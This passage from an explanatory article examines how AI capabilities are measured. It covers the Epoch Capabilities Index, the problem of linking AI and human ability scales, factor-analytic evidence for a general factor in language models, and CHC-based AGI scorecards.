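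Gignac and Ilić also suggest that short benchmarks could make direct comparisons with people practical. A volunteer can answer 60 questions, but not several thousand. Shortening the test solves only the problem of time, but the questions could still function differently for people than for language models. If nearly all adults pass a question that many of the 591 models failed, researchers also can't precisely estimate how difficult it is for people.

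### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from 41 benchmarks. The original method, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses this equation for the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

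$C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. This is the two-parameter equation with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage score in place of a probability. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Most systems have taken only some of the benchmarks. The 2025 data contained 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method fills the gaps using systems that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one. Their scores show how much harder the new one is, which places systems that took only one of the two on the same scale. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct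 comparisons between systems.

The equation doesn't determine the zero point or unit of the capability scale. The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by a constant and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

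On this scale, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original fit, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponded to 0.84 units of capability. At that rate, if one model were expected to score 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model two points ahead would be expected to score about 52%.

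A lead this small is also uncertain. Epoch's estimates for the summer of 2026 put GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch fits all the systems and benchmarks together, so new results can change a system's estimate even if nobody has tested it again. By 23 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By then, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5.

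Systems with the same overall score on the index can also have different abilities. Epoch calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics, with 170, but lower in software engineering, with 164 to Claude's 167. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared predicted and actual scores. Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench. In the terms of item response theory, these benchmarks function differently for systems from different companies.

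Despite such exceptions, a single number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. This result concerns only benchmarks, however. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two systems at the top of the index in November 2026 still failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

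Because the index uses whole benchmarks, it treats two systems that both score 60% on a benchmark as equal there, even though they may have passed largely different questions. Another consequence, Ho and colleagues note, is that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. They would prefer results for individual questions, but these aren't available for many benchmarks.

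### What would link the scales

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad capability that is useful for many tasks. But an ECI of 166 can't be compared with an IQ of 166, because an IQ of 100 is the average of a human norm group, while an ECI of 100 is the level of MPT-30B, a language model from June 2023. Epoch warns that "absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing systems with each other.

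A $\theta$ from a scale fitted only to AI systems depends on which systems are in the sample. On a human scale, a $\theta$ of 2 means better than about 98% of the norm group, but on a scale that sets the average of 591 language models to 0, it means well above the average of those models. Adding several hundred weak language models to the sample would raise the $\theta$ of all the others, even though none of them had improved.

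To connect two such scales, researchers need items that both groups have taken. Koch and colleagues used six common puzzles to put ten groups of applicants on one scale. With people and language models, the calculation would work like this. Suppose that three shared items have the same discrimination in both groups but the following difficulties on the two separate scales:

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for language models | Difference |
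|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an item is equally hard for test-takers of equal ability in both groups, any difference between its two difficulties comes from the scales' different zero points. Adding that difference to a language model's $\theta$ converts it to the human scale. The difference is 2 for each of the first two items, which places an average language model, with a $\theta$ of 0, at 2 on the human scale, an IQ of 130. The difference is 0 for the third item, which places the model at 0, an IQ of 100. The average of all three differences places it at 1.33, an IQ of 120.

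At least one of the items must function differently for the two groups, but the answers alone don't show which. If the third puzzle contains a picture that language models misread, the link should use the first two. If the first two were in the training data, the third may be the only one suitable for the link. Analysts normally rely on the items that agree with each other, assuming that most items work the same way for everyone. This is reasonable for two groups of people when a few items stand out from dozens that agree. It is much less safe when difficulties for people and language models correlate at .5 or below, because there may be no majority that agrees.

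Fixing the difficulties at their human values, as Song and Hong did, still assumes that the linking items work the same way for people and AI, and it makes every item a linking item. Song and Hong used the human scale to find mismatches, without assuming that the language model and people share a trait. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* also scores simulated students with human item parameters, and describes the resulting abilities as directly comparable to the human distribution, which is true only if the items are free of differential functioning.

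Researchers therefore need a reason other than the scores to trust the linking items. Using unpublished questions, and presenting them in both words and pictures, would remove some of the doubt. Researchers could also define a task's difficulty by what it demands rather than by how many test-takers fail it.

Linking the ECI to people would be harder still, because its items are whole benchmarks, and some of these have ranked people and AI systems in opposite orders. Most people can solve nearly all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many language models have done well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI. A link through GPQA would place those models far above the average person and a link through ARC-AGI would place them far below, and no single shift of the scale can reproduce both results.

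## Whether language models show a general factor of ability

People's scores on different ability tests correlate at about .45 to .50 on average, according to research cited in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarize it with a general factor of intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on a similar pattern among AI systems, because one number could not predict scores on dozens of benchmarks unless those scores rose and fell together. Language models may therefore have a general factor too, but it need not be the same one psychologists find in people.

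### What the factor summarises

If every pair of tests correlates at $r$, a single factor can account for all the correlations, with each test having a loading of $\sqrt{r}$. The factor then explains a share $r$ of the variance in scores. For human tests, this share is 45 to 50%, close to the 40 to 50% that studies usually report.

A general factor summarises differences between test-takers. If all the members of a group had exactly the same abilities, the group would have no general factor, even if each member could solve every problem. So a factor that explains half the variance in scores doesn't necessarily produce half of any test-taker's reasoning.

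*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists but disagree about whether such a capacity underlies it. Factor analyses of language models test for the statistical pattern.

### Ilić and Gignac's 591 language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI systems. They removed near-duplicates in several steps, the last of which dropped models with the same number of parameters and very similar names. This left 591 models. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

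The researchers chose 12 tests, three for each of four broad abilities in the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They expected a general factor above four broad ones, as in people. All the tests correlated positively with one another, and the correlations averaged .73 and ranged from .35 to .99.

But the planned measurement model failed. It produced negative variances for two of the four broad abilities, and a variance can't be negative because it is an average of squares. Ilić and Gignac may have grouped some tests under the wrong abilities. They had classed both HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and a set of elementary mathematics questions as fluid reasoning, but the two correlated at only .45. HellaSwag correlated at .95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading.

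They then looked for a structure that did fit. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size, suggested a single factor, but one-factor and two-factor structures both fitted poorly. They reported a bifactor model, with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a separate factor behind the tests of knowledge and reading. The model also lets three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside the factors, and the researchers added one of these pairs because the fit statistics indicated that this would improve the fit. This model fitted well, with a CFI of .984, and its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

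Equations chosen to fit one set of data usually fit new data less well, so the bifactor structure needs to be confirmed on other systems. The structure also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* (2026) considers unlikely for human abilities. The positive correlations don't depend on any of these choices and are the study's most secure result.

Among the 577 systems in this part of the analysis, general factor scores correlated at .54 with parameter count, so a straight-line fit to size explained about 29% of the variance in scores. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

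### One factor or several

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was .56. The researchers labelled the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The three factors together explained 82% of the variance and correlated with one another at between .22 and .51.

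The strongest evidence for separate abilities came from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Instruction-tuned systems tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of .44) and worse on language modelling (−.50). If both reflected a single general ability, they would have moved in the same direction. Ilić and Gignac could not have found this split because none of their 12 tests measured next-word prediction.

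The evidence for the reasoning factor is weaker. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, and the next-best system scored 1.0, so the factor may mostly reflect how these two closely related systems differ from the rest. The sample also had barely more systems than tasks, and the equations fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of .70, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

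Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. This method, which is related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The first component, an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly coding.

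Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line ($R^2$ above .9) with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. At least within a family, then, the general dimension among language models has a known physical correlate, far stronger than anything comparable in people.

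### Factor analyses of newer systems

The pattern has held up in larger and more recent data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in 156 language models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, also found one in leaderboard results from 6 July 2026, which covered 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate professional work or multi-step tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single factor for creative tasks, and this factor weakened only slightly when the researchers removed the part of the scores related to fluid reasoning.

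These percentages need a fair human comparison. If $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first principal component explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

which is larger when there are fewer tests. The last column of the table shows what each study would have found if its tests had correlated at .475, the middle of the human range. For the two studies that used factor analysis, the figure is simply $r$.

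| Study | AI systems | Tests | Share of variance | Share at human correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 48% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | 54% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 48% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 58% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% | 56% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 52% |

In every case the general dimension is stronger than human correlations would produce.

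Other analyses find more than one dimension. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors are larger than random data would produce. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 60 language models and 44 benchmarks, using more lenient rules for how many factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to data that don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities.

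Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores, while the second was barely larger than expected by chance. Systems scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

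A dimension that accounts for little of the variation in scores can still improve predictions. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. For the four work-related benchmarks, a simple average of the remaining scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which worked best overall, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences between these systems.

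### Training data and compute

A general factor can arise without any general ability. Across towns, the numbers of schools, dentists and bus stops all correlate, because larger towns have more of all three. Language models' scores on different tests could similarly correlate because models trained with more resources do better on all of them.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested for a general factor of ability using language models' scores on 19 sets of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between sets was .64. It fell to .48, about the same as for human tests, after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters could predict.

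A rough calculation shows why size is not the whole explanation. If size explains a share $s$ of the variance on every test, removing it changes a correlation of $r$ to

$$\frac{r - s}{1 - s}$$

Controlling for size would reduce the correlation of .64 to zero only if size explained 64% of the variance on each test. In Kearns's data it explained between 12% and 52%. However, parameter count is only part of a system's training resources, and a measure that also included the amount and quality of the training data might explain more.

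Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such data, which explained 72% of the tests' shared variance, is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns rescaled the scores and included size in the equations, two factors replaced it, explaining 41% and 36%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. So the split came from the rescaling and doesn't show that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

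Shared training data is harder to examine because most leading developers keep theirs secret. Krakauer suggests that overlapping data could produce the correlations, but overlap alone can't, since training every system on the same text doesn't make the systems differ. Differences in how much text they were trained on, or how well it was filtered, could produce the correlations. More web text would include more history and more mathematics, so a system trained on it would do better at both even if the two subjects had nothing else in common.

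Epoch AI's essay describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds produce the same correlations. The essay treats the Claude dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its systems did not become equally good at mathematics. A stronger test would be whether the general dimension predicts performance on an unusual task no developer had prepared for, though outsiders can't be sure which tasks those are without access to the training data.

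### Near-copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traces 21 public systems with the same design to six originals. A study that treated them as 21 independent test-takers would overstate how much evidence it had, and its results could depend heavily on which original had the most descendants.

Near-copies don't seem to create the general factor, though. Ilić and Gignac got similar results after discarding 85% of their systems to remove near-copies, although they had to judge similarity partly by name. Zhu's data listed some systems several times, at different settings for how long they reason. Keeping one entry per system raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. We would expect that share to fall if duplicates were creating the general factor.

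### Long and similar tests

Measurement error lowers correlations, and long tests have less of it. Half of Ilić and Gignac's tests had 300 or more questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired. The correlation between two tests without measurement error would be

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the tests' reliabilities. Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of .97 for their tests and .88 for the parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which they think is closer to .75 or .80 in practice. With these figures, the correlation for language models rises from .73 to .75, and a human correlation of .475 rises to between .54 and .63. Reliability therefore explains part of the gap between people and language models, perhaps half of it. When the researchers used only their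 six shortest tests, the average correlation was .63.

The tests were also similar to one another. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. The tests of European and American history correlated at .97, which made them nearly redundant. Similar tests correlate more strongly in people too. Scores on the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at .55 to .60, which is higher than the correlation among scores on a full range of tests.

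Later studies with more varied tests make similarity between questions a weaker explanation for the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding benchmarks, and .68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If similar questions were the main cause, the correlation between different kinds should be much lower. But nearly all these benchmarks test tasks that developers want their systems to do well, so they are still less varied than they appear.

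### A wide gap between weak and strong systems

The range of systems in the sample may matter most. Suppose that mathematics and history scores are completely unrelated within each of two generations of language models, with a standard deviation of 10 points on both tests. The newer generation averages 40 points higher on both. If a researcher pools equal numbers from the two generations, the variance of each test is $100 + 400 = 500$ and the covariance is 400, so the correlation is

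$$\frac{400}{500} = .8$$

This is higher than the .73 that Ilić and Gignac found, although knowing that one system is better than its contemporaries at mathematics does not help predict its history score. Their data may contain a milder version of this pattern. Scores on the two history tests were bunched towards the extremes, with fewer systems in the middle than an even spread would give, as happens when a sample mixes a weak group with a strong one.

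Researchers can check whether the gap between old and new systems explains the general factor by removing the trend over time and analysing how far each system scores above or below what its release date predicts. In Krakauer's data, this lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero or twice as large. The correction may also remove too much, since part of the trend could be a real improvement in general ability. A general dimension remains in both studies after the correction, so the gap between old and new systems inflates the factor but doesn't fully explain it.

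Krakauer also suggests that the general dimension is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among systems from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train systems to reason at length before answering. If scores on four tests correlated as strongly as they do among people, the figure would be 61%. But the later group contained four systems, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows no sign of a collapse.

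### Whether it is the human general factor

When all the tests correlate positively, every test has a positive weight on the first component. Finding a general factor therefore adds little to knowing that the correlations are positive, and anything that makes them positive will produce a general factor. To show that language models have the same general factor as humans, researchers would need evidence of measurement invariance, which is still missing for ability tests.

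The available comparisons with people are mixed. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the best indicator of the general factor was a set of algebra and statistics questions. In people, arithmetic is also a strong indicator, but fluid reasoning is usually the best. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten systems matrix puzzles, a common test of fluid reasoning, as pictures. The systems' scores were almost unrelated to their average on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of .09), but this may only be because some of them misread the pictures.

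Haznitrama and colleagues also used a memory game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens. People did worse when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and were almost perfect when they could see a record of their moves. The language models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. Across the study's tasks, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the same versions as people did, and their patterns of difficulty matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. The human group had only 11 people, and newer models have since been released.

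The correlations that remain after removing the general factor might also show whether models' abilities are structured like human ones. Krakauer found that most of these correlations between five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −.24, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But removing a component that weights five tests about equally forces the average to be close to $-1/(5-1) = -.25$, whatever the tests measure, so the negative average isn't evidence of specialisation. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding. This differs from the classification of human abilities, which would put the two kinds of mathematics together, but the result comes from only 19 systems.

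Defenders of the comparison can reply that the cause of the human general factor is disputed too. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small processes and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop. On either account, people have a general factor without having a single general ability. Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans, whose minds differ from ours. If these count as general factors, a factor that comes from training compute should count as well.

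This is a good reply to the claim that the factor in language models isn't real, but it doesn't show that the factor is the same one found in humans. A general factor in dogs describes how dogs differ from one another, and gives no reason to place a dog on a human IQ scale. Similarly, correlations between benchmarks support predictions about how one language model compares with others, but not about how it compares with people.

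## Applying human ability taxonomies to AI

Below the general factor, the CHC model lists broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, which psychologists use to describe a person's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers have turned such lists into scorecards for AI, mainly to judge how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. But the CHC list comes from correlations among people's test scores, and the abilities of language models may not divide the same way. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit four of the broad abilities to 591 language models.

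### From the CHC model to an AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped create the CHC model, is a co-author.

They measure this with ten components. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in one of McGrew's versions of the model. To get from 16 to ten, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out four abilities that concern smell, touch, the sense of movement and motor skill, because they want to test the mind and not the body. They combine general with specialist knowledge, and three kinds of speed into one. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, as newer versions of the CHC model do. Each component is worth ten points:

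| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Systems earn points by reaching pass marks. Matrix puzzles, for example, are worth four points, two for puzzles described in words and two for puzzles shown in pictures. The researchers keep two private sets of puzzles and convert a system's results into a percentile of the human population. In each format, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. A system at the 89th percentile therefore gets the same credit as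 one at the 50th.

Other pass marks come from AI benchmarks or school exams. A system earns both points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It earns both points for science by getting the top grade in two Advanced Placement science exams, which American pupils take for college credit. Accurate transcription of clear and noisy speech is worth four points, as are the matrix puzzles, while planning is worth one.

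The human standard for earning a point therefore varies. Full marks require performance at the 90th percentile of the population on the matrix puzzles, at roughly the 80th percentile of the pupils who take them on the science exams, and only at the average of well-educated adults on the speed tests. Hendrycks and colleagues report no total score for any person. A total of 100% would require competition-level algebra and some multivariable calculus, and they acknowledge that it represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area. Many well-educated adults would fall short of that, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of a typical adult's ability.

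No official score for a 2026 system appears to exist. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 running in agent software would beat GPT-5's total score, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Stronger systems have come out since then, so the published scores are useful for understanding the method but not for judging current AI.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

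*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, but mostly different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties.

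The two frameworks classify mental abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate component, while the DeepMind team treats it as a kind of memory. The DeepMind team also puts working memory under executive functions and fluid reasoning under problem solving. Speed is worth ten points in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework but isn't a faculty in DeepMind's.

The DeepMind team's plan for human norms is more careful. They want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The tasks should be private, and a third party should check them. The team would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total.

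This is still only a plan, and the published profiles describe three imaginary systems. The team found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

Profiles of percentiles are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately. But suppose that people's scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of faculties correlates at .5, about the average for human ability tests. The share of people who are below the median on all $k$ faculties is then

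$$\frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

A system that scored just above the median on each of the ten faculties would therefore outscore only about one person in 11 on all of them.

### Digit span

Both frameworks use labels from human psychology. Whether a label fits an AI system depends on why the test measures that ability in people. In a digit span test, a person hears a series of digits and repeats it, and most people can manage about seven. The test measures the limited capacity of short-term memory because the person has to repeat the digits from memory.

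A language model's input remains available while it writes its answer, so repeating a list of digits is more like copying them from a page. This probably explains language models' very high scores on the Wechsler memory tests. Letting people keep the list in front of them wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly everyone would get a perfect score and the test would no longer measure memory in people either.

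"Working memory" would be the right label only if a language model had a limit that shows up even when it can reread everything, such as when it tracks a list through hundreds of changes. Models with a higher limit should also reason better, as people with more working memory tend to. The text tasks in *A Definition of AGI* are too easy to reveal such a limit. In one, the model starts with the numbers 10, 20 and 30, adds 40 and reverses the list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on the text tasks.

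Burnell and colleagues regard short-term and long-term memory as features of the human brain that may not apply to AI. They avoid some of the difficulty by proposing to measure how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so.

This choice affects the most striking result in the AGI score, the zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. A language model that starts every session afresh fails automatically, and it does lack an ability that people have. But many products now save notes and reread them later. The DeepMind team would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so the notes would count. Under the Hendrycks framework, they would count only if the tester didn't regard them as an external tool.

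### Processing speed

Moving a language model to faster chips can raise its speed score, and with it the AGI score, because the unchanged model gives the same answers sooner. A busy network could lower both scores. This problem doesn't arise with people, since a person's mind can't be moved to different hardware.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties for this reason. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, and recommend measuring it separately on every task. Measuring it seems right for anyone choosing a product, because a slow answer can be useless whatever makes it slow.

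To treat speed as an ability of the language model, testers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the equipment, such as the number of tokens the model writes before reaching a correct answer. They would also need to show that models that need fewer tokens do better on other tests, as quick people tend to. The category is disputed even for people. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* includes the treatment of mental speed among five criticisms of the CHC model.

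### Knowledge and reasoning

People who know a lot also tend to reason well, so psychologists need other evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. Some of it comes from how people develop. Fluid reasoning ability peaks at an earlier age than knowledge, as Kyllonen notes, and schooling adds to knowledge more directly than to reasoning. A language model doesn't age, and the same training gives it both its facts and any ability to reason.

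It is also hard to tell which ability a question tests. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the same puzzle can test reasoning in one system and knowledge in another whose training data included the solution.

As a substitute for age and schooling, researchers could give one copy of a language model extra training on facts and another copy extra training on reasoning problems, then test both on new questions. If each kind of training mainly improved the matching ability, researchers would have good reason to keep the two labels.

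The published scores show slight signs of such a separation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 points, while the knowledge score rose only from 8 to 9. But GPT-4 was already near the maximum for knowledge, so that score could hardly rise. Also, because points depend on pass marks, a moderate improvement in reasoning can produce a large jump in points.

### "The Catastrophic Paradox"

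Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried four CHC abilities on systems including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and concluded that using human frameworks for language models is a category error, like judging a river's athleticism by its speed. The evidence is a conflict between two ways of marking the same 1,800 answers. One required an exact match with the expected answer. For the other, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The average scores were:

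| Ability | Exact match | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 42% | 59% |
| Knowledge | 100% | 37% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 26% | 71% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 50% |

The abstract describes the knowledge results inconsistently, first as exact-match accuracy "approaching zero" and then as 100% for every system. The detailed results agree with the second, but the paper's example shows the opposite pattern. When a language model is asked for the capital of France, it replies with a full sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match but passes the judge.

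Three of the rows are easy to explain. Language models often answer in sentences, and exact matching marks those answers wrong. A tester can fix this by asking for the answer alone.

The knowledge row can't be right. An answer that matches the expected one word for word is correct by definition, so the judge should have accepted all of them, but it accepted about a third. The most likely explanation is a marking fault, such as a program that counted every reply to a knowledge question as a match. Reddy calculates that if every answer were a coin toss, the probability of eight systems all getting perfect scores on 50 questions would be about $10^{-120}$. This rules out luck but not a faulty program, which would give the same perfect scores every time.

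The IQ scores have problems too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121.4 by one calculation method and 80.7 by the other. Four systems get exactly 85, 100 or 115 by both methods, and these scores look more like default values than measurements. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as GPT-4 on all four abilities, however the answers were marked, yet its IQ is 85 and GPT-4's is 99. More than half of GPT-4's responses were invalid. Reddy also doesn't identify the people used to calculate the human average.

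A category error would give us reason to doubt what a correctly marked score means, but it could not make an answer wrong when it is identical to the answer key. Reddy's conclusion may still be true, but these data don't support it.

### The taxonomy as a checklist

A list of human abilities can be useful even if language models aren't organised that way internally, because someone who tests only what AI systems are known for may never notice what they can't do. The AGI score showed that GPT-5 lacks long-term storage, which no mathematics exam would have revealed. Kyllonen thinks the main advantage of a human taxonomy is that it justifies choosing some tasks over others. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes 14 abilities for describing AI systems and allows that a system may have some without the others.

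Using the list this way doesn't require claiming measurement invariance or a shared structure. It supports statements such as "this system passed the speech tasks and failed the storage tasks". The tasks still have to be good, and passing a few of them doesn't establish the whole ability.

The CHC list can miss abilities that nearly all adults share equally. Ackerman, a psychologist writing for the OECD, calls human ability testing "fundamentally mismatched" with judging whether AI can replace people, because psychologists built it around differences between individuals. An ability without such differences produces no correlations, so factor analysis can't find it, even though a machine might lack it. The DeepMind list also draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so it is more likely to include such abilities. Neither list is likely to cover everything. Burnell and colleagues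 expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their taxonomy, and point out that some can already perceive with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

A list of abilities doesn't determine how much each one should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the CHC model fixes the domains of the AGI score, but the testers still choose the weights, the memory conditions and the way to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten components equally because they don't know which matter most in AI.

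Even with equal weights, the same answers can produce different totals depending on how abilities are grouped into components. If storage and retrieval were a single component, as in the 16-ability version of the CHC model, and their scores were averaged, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. If mathematics and reasoning were combined this way instead, it would fall to 54%.

The method of combining the scores matters even more. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that adding points lets a strength make up for a serious weakness. He repeats the calculation with a range of averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees, and takes the mean of the results. On the version of the scores he used, this lowers GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

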